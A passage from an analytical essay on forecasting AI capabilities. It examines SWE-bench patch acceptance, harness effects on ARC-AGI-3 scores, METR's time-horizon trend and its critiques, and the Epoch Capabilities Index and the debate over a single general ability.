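For a forecast, it matters more whether the gap is growing. The share of the 95 tasks whose patches passed the tests rose from 32% for the oldest model in the study, from mid-2024, to 66% for the newest, from September 2025, or roughly 28 points a year. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, which would remove about a third of the rise, but the standard error of that difference is 5.5 points. Among only the models that held the record when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the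 three projects acceptance rose faster than the score. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that the score exaggerates how fast models are improving, despite strong evidence that it overstates how many patches are ready to use.

METR also looked for good patches that failed the tests and found such a patch for only one of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, possibly because OpenAI had selected the tasks most likely to be faulty. Another possible reason is that a patch can fix an issue in an unexpected way and still be too untidy for a maintainer to accept.

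The agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. Better instructions or a round of comments might have fixed many of the rejected patches.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. These are some of the scores, by how much reasoning the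 testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000, than the Standard run that scored 62.7%, which cost about $26,000.

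OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model's 99.9% score as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. The same day, Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported both that score, which used a custom adapter, and the 62.7% the model scored with the Standard harness. Many reports nevertheless compared 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With the same harness for both models, the gain is 55 points instead of 92, which is 40% smaller but still enormous.

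The 99.9% score is a valid measure of what Astra can do with OpenAI's software around it, but 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with Sol, unless Sol has also been run with the adapter. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them.

SWE-bench scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. The record mixes models that received a few files from a search program with later agents that could explore a project themselves. The Center for AI Safety therefore runs its own tests of models on SWE-bench Pro, and *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware and software used because they may affect the results. A forecast of what programmers will be able to do with AI should include harness improvements, since companies will presumably keep making them, but a forecast based on training compute should hold the harness fixed to avoid attributing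 gains from better harnesses to the extra compute.

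## METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work, so it has no fixed ceiling, unlike a SWE-bench score. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters have since extended the trend to tasks that take people weeks or months. The growth is fairly well established for the software tasks that METR uses. It is much less clear what a horizon of a given length means, or whether the trend applies to other work.

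### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR's first version had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 represent single steps in a programmer's work and take people 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours and cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The other seven are machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. Some examples:

| Human time | Task |
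|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Say which of four files is a shell script |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster |

METR first times professionals on the tasks. They know the field but not the particular project, and they get the same instructions and automatic scoring as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked enough valid times for 29% of the tasks in the current version of its task set and used an expert's estimate for those.

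METR then runs each model several times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how fast success falls off each time the task length doubles. METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so that twenty crossword tasks don't count twenty times. At a 50% chance, the left side of the formula is zero, which gives the time horizon h:

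h = 2^(α/β)

With invented values of α = 5.7 and β = 0.6, h is 2^9.5, or about 724 minutes. That is roughly 12 hours. The same curve gives the model's chances on tasks of other lengths:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 2.4 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 36% |
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 9% |

A model with a 12-hour horizon fails some one-hour tasks and completes some that take a person three working days. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, which may be a few minutes.

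Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build the exponential trend into the data.

### The series since GPT-4

Most of the values below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last value is a lower bound that METR published in May 2026.

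| Released | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

METR has revised its method. In January 2026, it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. In March, it corrected a modelling error, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR tracks new results on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but some models appear there late or not at all because its staff have limited time.

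Recent values are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon well, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) adds that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for the very long tasks are more often guesses. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

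By the middle of the year, METR's task suite could no longer give a usable time horizon for the best models. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. In June, it got three incompatible values for GPT-5.6 Sol and called none of them robust. A forecaster's choice among the three would determine the trend, so it is safer to leave that model out.

Such wide intervals affect estimates of the long-run trend less than estimates of the recent trend. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 7.5 times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time is 5.5 months, and if it is at the top, 3.5 months. Over the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, with a range of 2.1 to 4.7 months. The evidence that horizons grow exponentially is therefore much stronger than the evidence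 that the growth has sped up.

The two doubling times that forecasters quote most often differ because they cover different periods. Using the new suite, and old estimates for the three oldest models, METR (2026) got 196 days for the whole series since 2019, the same as before, and 89 days for the models since 2024 alone. The Epoch Capabilities Index also starts rising faster in 2024, which is some evidence that the change is real.

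### From twelve hours to a month

Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the horizon would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. The later data give much earlier dates. Going from 12 hours to 167 is a 13.9-fold increase, which is 3.8 doublings:

3.8 × 89 days = 338 days, or about 11 months

3.8 × 196 days = 745 days, or about two years

Counted from February 2026, that means January 2027 or February 2028. The uncertainty about the starting point matters as much as the choice of trend:

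| Opus 4.6's true horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 15 months | 2.7 years |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 11 months | 2.0 years |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 4 months | 9 months |

By comparison, the March correction hardly matters. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or one month on the faster trend.

Such a calculation can go wrong quickly, as Cotra's forecast did. In January 2026, she extended the long-run trend from Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon and got somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of the year. Because the recent trend might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6 came out in February with a time horizon of about 12 hours, only one doubling short of her median with ten months to go. Cotra, who had since joined METR, concluded that she had been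 much too conservative. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR would be able to measure it.

One noisy result isn't enough to tell which trend is right. The low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the horizon may have grown much less than it seems. But Cotra had forecast too low in the same way as Todd, by compromising between an old trend and a faster recent one.

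### Does each doubling mean the same?

The trend line treats every doubling of the time horizon as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each system's ability together from the systems' successes and failures. They then compared each task's difficulty for AI with the time it takes people.

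Overall, the time a task takes people correlates strongly with its difficulty for AI. But between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly increases with task length. A small improvement can therefore take a system from a true horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger improvement. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

The researchers checked their curve by predicting results for families of tasks left out of the fit. The curve did better than METR's straight-line version on all 12 measures, and the improvement came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these systems, the new estimate lies outside METR's 95% interval.

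This weakens METR's units more than its trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability without converting them into minutes, the points almost coincided with METR's published ones after rescaling. Apparently, METR's method measures ability well, but its conversion of ability into minutes is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

The bigger problem for the forecast of a month-long horizon is that the longest tasks take about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises with length beyond that. If difficulty levels off again for a stretch, the horizon could jump from 30 hours to 300 with little improvement in the models. It could also stall while the models keep improving, if difficulty starts to rise more steeply. Neither outcome could be predicted from the existing data.

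In a 2026 critique, Gregory Lewis questions the trend's exponential shape. He argues that the time people need to complete a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If each extra unit of difficulty doubles that time, and AI ability rises by one unit every four months, the horizon doubles every four months. The exponential growth then comes from the human completion times, while AI ability improves at a steady rate.

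METR's points match the ability estimates, which fits this account because it means that ability has risen along a fairly straight line. So the graph is poor evidence that AI progress speeds itself up. The forecast could still be right, and task length in hours still matters to an employer who pays by the hour. A steady rise in ability will produce month-long horizons on schedule if difficulty and human time keep the same relationship.

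### A rival curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the same data fit a curve that levels off. They took 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

h = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁ × d + δ₂)))

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fit put the turning point, after which growth slows, on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Kwa and colleagues had also considered a sigmoid but found a turning point far in the future.

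The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is biased towards the sigmoid. They fitted their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises errors in its logarithm. Under their measure, the few longest horizons determine the result, and an estimate of 8 minutes for GPT-4, double the real value, adds almost nothing to the error.

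Later models provide a better test. A sigmoid of this form reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of about 3 hours, so the ceiling can't be much above 6 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, and the estimate for Mythos Preview is at least 16. The Mythos Preview figure would exceed the ceiling, though the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 would still fit under it.

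Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two sigmoids, and it is harder to dismiss:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The "base" sigmoid represents gains from larger models and better data. The "reasoning" sigmoid represents gains from training models to reason before they answer, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. The model multiplies the two, so a new technology can keep the total growing while gains from an older one level off. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the base sigmoid and June 2026 for the reasoning one. The model matches METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

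Ge and colleagues' model is a worked-out version of Branwen's picture of progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. It has more parameters than METR's line and only 15 data points to fit, so a fairly good fit was almost guaranteed. Ge and colleagues consider both their model and continued exponential growth plausible. METR's results from November 2026 show no levelling off, which counts against the date in June. The general idea is much harder to refute, because someone who believes it can explain any further growth by adding a third S-shaped curve.

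### What a 50% chance means

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises METR's tasks as diverse, challenging and carefully made. One of them, a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. He objects to the graph's vertical axis because he finds it strange to measure a problem's difficulty by how long it takes humans, and then to rate an AI system by the problems it gets right only half the time. He also complains that METR dropped the careful qualifications of its technical paper from its blog and tweets.

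Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that these are about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons but grow at a similar rate. If that ratio holds, requiring 80% success delays every forecast by 2.3 doublings, or 7 months on the fast trend and 15 on the slow one.

The ratio doesn't always hold. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's original results as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly eleven. The 50% figure was a record, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so someone who needed reliable work would have seen little or no progress in that release.

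A 50% success rate can also describe two different kinds of model. One has an even chance on every task, so a user who can recognise a good answer only has to run it a few times. The other always solves half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so rerunning it doesn't help. Nguyen and Fithian's figures suggest that real models are closer to the second kind. In 83% of the cases where a model attempted the same task several times, every attempt had the same outcome. That figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, with the success probabilities from METR's fit.

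It is also unclear why success falls as tasks get longer. A model may risk a fatal mistake in every minute of work, or longer tasks may be more likely to contain a step it can't do at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a horizon curve alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and that repeated runs on the same task can be enough only under assumptions that haven't been verified with METR's data.

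In its simplest version, the first explanation assumes that the risk of failure per minute is constant and the same for every task. The chance of success then falls as exp(−λt), and the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's results don't fit this, because its 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon or less. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's formula with an exponential decay on mathematical puzzles and found that they gave similar horizons and nearly the same ranking of models. A curve that summarises results well therefore doesn't necessarily show how models fail.

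### Whose hours, and which tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further than Marcus and argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. One reason he gives is that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers.

The original paper relied on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours, but there were only a few attempts per task, and many of the attempts at longer tasks failed. METR's own check also supports Witkin's concern about who was timed. On a small set of changes to METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. Measured against people who know the code that well, a 12-hour horizon might shrink to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

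Errors in the human times affect the growth rate much less. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the slope of the line stays the same. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this in practice. Allowing for uncertain human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

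The exception is an error that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizons of recent models are too low compared with those of older ones. True growth would then be faster than METR reports, the opposite of what Witkin suspects.

His other main reason is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he mostly quotes METR on this. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgment about what counts as a good result. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. METR's study of SWE-bench patches shows that automatic scoring can miss a lot.

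Kwa and colleagues had tried to measure the effect of such differences by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. At equal length, models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. The doubling time was shorter on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's own tasks. These results are good evidence against the view that all the progress is on tidy problems, but weaker evidence against Witkin's argument, because even the messiest tasks in the comparison had automatic scoring and clear instructions. Kwa and colleagues don't rule out that progress is much slower on the work that automating a programmer's job would require.

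Outside software, the time-horizon method sometimes fails. When METR applied it to other kinds of tasks in 2025, it found that the time humans needed hardly predicted models' success at understanding videos, and it doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. Nguyen and Fithian cite a later study by Mertens and colleagues (2026) that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a two-hour task is no harder for a model than a ten-minute one, "AI can now do two-hour tasks" has little meaning. The domain therefore needs to be specified whenever a time horizon is reported. Within software, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI companies' records of real work show much shorter horizons than METR's trend implies.

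### The update of November 2026

METR responded to the saturation of its suite by adding new tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate publicly available models on skills that matter for automating AI research. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. They report a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is closer to the fast trend than to the slow one. At that rate, going from 12 hours to 167 would take about 14 months.

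For many of the longest tasks, the human time is an estimate, because timing several experts for weeks on each one would be extremely expensive. The new doubling time therefore depends more than the old one on how well people can guess how long a project would take. If they tend to underestimate very long projects, as people often do with their own, the recent horizons are too short.

Models did much worse on tasks where success requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely cause is that reinforcement learning is much harder to use for choosing a research direction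 than for programming or mathematics, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results. The results support Witkin's complaint about automatic scoring more strongly than METR's earlier comparison of messy and tidy tasks did. They don't yet show how fast models are improving at such work, because a score of zero useful evaluations gives no rate of improvement. Like the flat scores on BIG-Bench, that zero also doesn't show that the ability is far off. A forecaster could learn more from a finer scale, such as how many hours an expert would need to edit each design before METR could use it.

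## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the question of a single general ability

METR's time horizon comes from one suite of tasks, which became too easy for the best models in 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines about 40 benchmarks into one number per model, so harder benchmarks can still distinguish models when older ones saturate. People cite the ECI as evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024. That conclusion assumes that models have something like a single general ability, and that equal differences on the index mean equal differences in that ability.

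### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Because a benchmark can't separate models that all score close to 0% or all close to 100%, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, linked benchmarks of different difficulty. They assumed that each model has a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is a form of item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, except that here a whole benchmark counts as one question. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Solving the formula for capability gives:

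C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose that model X scores 88% and model Y 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1:

X: ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

Y: ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1

X is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and Y is one unit below it, so X is three units more capable than Y. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

The same formula can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose X also takes a newer benchmark, again with a slope of 1, and scores 27%. X is then one unit below the new benchmark's difficulty and two units above the old benchmark's, so the new benchmark is three units harder. If model Z takes only the new benchmark and scores 50%, Z is one unit above X and four units above Y.

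Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores of about 200 models. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. GPT-5 had an index of 2.7 on the original scale and has 150 on the current one, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130. An index of 150 therefore doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

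Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate algorithmic progress. They found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, halving about every 4.6 months. The earlier estimate from perplexity was a halving about every eight months. Part of the difference may come from newer models being trained on benchmark-like tasks.

### Faster growth since 2024

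The values up to November 2025 in this table come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the last value comes from Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Released | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 |

The index rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 and by 24.7 points in the next 21 months. Using data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score has grown 90% faster since April 2024, at about 15 points a year instead of 8. It found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon from October 2024.

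Differences between models with similar scores are less certain. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to about half a year of growth at the recent rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more carefully, on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results and checked how well they predicted later ones. It then added one more result to the early set and repeated the test.

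On ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions, so progress on it shows no acceleration.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 is different because models get only five attempts at working code and no external tools, and developers haven't focused reinforcement learning on those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could have missed a real acceleration.

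Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well as the pair of lines did, so the results give forecasters little guidance about the distant future. A straight line adds the same number of points every year, while a hyperbola, one of the curves Epoch AI tried, reaches infinity on a particular date.

### Why models that do well on one test do well on others

One number can describe a model reasonably well only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they do. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests taken by 591 models. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people and explained it by a general factor, a single quantity that influences performance on every test.

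But a general factor can appear without a general ability. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, running speed, vocabulary and arithmetic would all correlate because older pupils are better at all three. Among ten-year-olds alone, running speed and arithmetic would correlate much less.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a University of Oxford thesis by Kearns (2025), argues that size in language models is analogous to age in people. It uses results on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. According to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, Kearns found that a single factor explained 72% of the variation shared by the tasks, and that this factor correlated with the number of parameters. When Kearns subtracted the score that a scaling law predicted for each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

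Those correlations, squared, show roughly what share of the variation two tasks have in common. That share falls from about 41% to 23%. Size therefore accounts for a large part of the common pattern, but models of the same size still differ in ways that affect many tasks at once.

Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model" to separate the two influences:

model size → capabilities → scores, with measurement error

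An ordinary factor model omits size, so its main factor largely measures how big a language model is. Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws don't account for measurement error, so flaws in a benchmark can be mistaken for ability. Kearns reports that the structured model, unlike the ordinary factor model, had no dominant factor, and that it fitted the scores better after adjusting for the number of parameters in each. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the observational scaling laws did.

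The general factor is still real. Larger models can do more, just as older pupils are better at arithmetic. The result matters for forecasting because it suggests why abilities have risen together. If developers improve a model by making it larger, a higher index is good evidence that untested abilities have improved too. But if they train it on programming and mathematics, the index may rise by the same amount while other abilities stay where they were. Since late 2024, developers have relied much more on this kind of targeted training, so the correlations from older models may not last.

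Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the results of 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in the results of 60. The number depends on both the data and the rule for when to stop counting.

### Two tests of economic benchmarks

Zhu asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that other tests miss. If they don't, a general index should already give employers the information they want. Zhu used data from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, as of July 2026. The main analysis used 96 models and settings with results on all 12 benchmarks. Four were "economic", including GDPval, which imitates professional assignments, and Terminal-Bench, in which models work through a computer's command line.

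Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used the release date instead. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks had in common, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of release date reduced the factor's share to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7.

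A structural test then checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Random numbers also produce apparent factors, so a second factor counts only if it is stronger than chance would usually produce. With 96 models, its eigenvalue, which measures its strength, had to exceed 1.57. The strongest candidate reached only 0.91, so the test found no sign that the economic benchmarks measure something separate.

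For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its interval excludes zero, so by this test a single number leaves out some information that helps predict the scores.

The two results are compatible. Random data can easily produce a fairly strong second factor in such a small sample, so the structural test misses weak patterns that still help with prediction. However, the advantage of three factors held only for linear prediction methods and reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. Three factors also helped at least as much with the eight other benchmarks, so whatever the average leaves out isn't specifically economic.

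A single index therefore gives a good first estimate of how a model will do on simulated office work. The 77% probably overstates how well it predicts, though, because the other three economic benchmarks were among the 11 used for each prediction. A forecaster with only academic test results might do worse. The study also compares test scores with other test scores, so it can't show how well an index predicts the results of real work.

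### Lewis on the missing interval scale

Even if a single general ability fully explained benchmark scores, that would not make each point on the index represent the same gain in ability. Gregory Lewis argues that Epoch's method can put models in roughly the right order but can't establish how far apart they are. If he is right, a claim that progress became 90% faster has no clear meaning.

His argument starts with the formula. Scores of 88% and 27% put two models three units apart only because Epoch AI uses the logistic curve, which is a convention. On that curve, the step from 88% to 99% is about 1.3 times as large as the step from 50% to 88%. On another common S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, the two steps are about equal. Several such curves often fit benchmark results about equally well.

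Lewis doesn't think this would change the graph much by itself. Replacing each model's index with its rank gives a similar result, with a correlation of about 0.97.

Lewis is more concerned that the method estimates models and benchmarks from the same scores. A steady rise in the index could mean that models are improving steadily, or that their progress is slowing while newer benchmarks respond more strongly to each small improvement. The method can distinguish these possibilities only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. He finds that implausible for 40 unrelated benchmarks. Without the assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

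His next premise is that people design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. From 2024 on, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared at the same time. These newer benchmarks have slopes that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The index may therefore have come to measure reasoning more than before, just as models were improving at it.

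Lewis then finds a similar boundary in METR's suite, between tasks that take people a few seconds and longer ones. A long task succeeds only if many steps go right, so a small improvement on each step can raise the score much more on long tasks than on single-step ones, as with long answers under all-or-nothing scoring. The best models' share of solved tasks started rising faster at around 25%, which is about where the very short tasks run out.

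An oddity in METR's results supports this. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks, and counting those failures as successes lowers its time horizon by about a quarter. This happens because METR fits one curve to all the tasks. Perfect results on short tasks make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Better performance should not shorten the horizon, so this result suggests that a single curve fits the two groups of tasks poorly.

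Lewis therefore concludes that the acceleration in both ECI and time horizons may be a single artefact of measurement. Both measures switched from less sensitive to more sensitive tests at about the time reasoning models arrived, so their agreement would be weak evidence that progress itself sped up. He says the evidence for this explanation is far from conclusive.

The argument about units is stronger than the one about the bend. Steeper slopes don't inflate the index if Epoch AI estimates them correctly, because the formula divides by the slope. On a benchmark with a slope of 1.5, the step from 27% to 88% counts as two units instead of three. The index exaggerates recent growth only if the estimated slopes of new benchmarks are too low. They may well be, because the method pulls all slopes towards a common value, and Lewis finds a larger difference between old and new benchmarks when he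 turns this off. But even if the method had not corrected for a 1.5-fold difference at all, steady progress would have looked 50% faster, not 90%. The shift towards reasoning tests might explain the rest, but its effect is harder to calculate.

### How far Epoch's checks answer him

Epoch AI's April 2026 report, which Lewis discusses, addresses some of these problems. If a company released one big improvement as ten small ones, a graph of ranks would show ten steps of progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared its data in four ways and reached the same conclusions each time. One of the four fills in the days between record-setting models so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

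The separate mathematics index could have the same fault as ECI, which makes it less helpful than it seems. Epoch AI built it from individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, which gives better estimates of difficulty, but it used the same logistic curve. Lewis also points out that only one of the index's main benchmarks is from before 2024, and that its slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the later ones.

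Epoch AI and Lewis can both explain why WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration. Epoch AI's explanation is that developers didn't train for that kind of task, while Lewis's is that it is a single benchmark, with no switch from old tests to new ones partway through. A benchmark of everyday skills that was finished before 2024 and is still hard for the best models would help to decide between these explanations. If progress on it also sped up, that would count against Lewis's.

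Epoch AI concedes that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Ho and colleagues also call a single number for capability over-simplified. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears from the graphs. Developers probably made faster progress on checkable problems after 2024, but whether "AI capability" in general sped up depends on how much weight one gives those problems.

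Some forecasts don't need equal units. For example, someone can use the index to predict next year's score on a particular benchmark, then check the prediction against the actual score. Lewis recommends specific questions like this, and considers economic measures such as revenue and employment the least bad summary of AI's overall progress.

### A second acceleration, inside Anthropic

If AI systems start to speed up AI research, an index like ECI might show it early. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method reliably detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, though real data are messier, as a later case shows.

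From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 people there for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They found that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR judged that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

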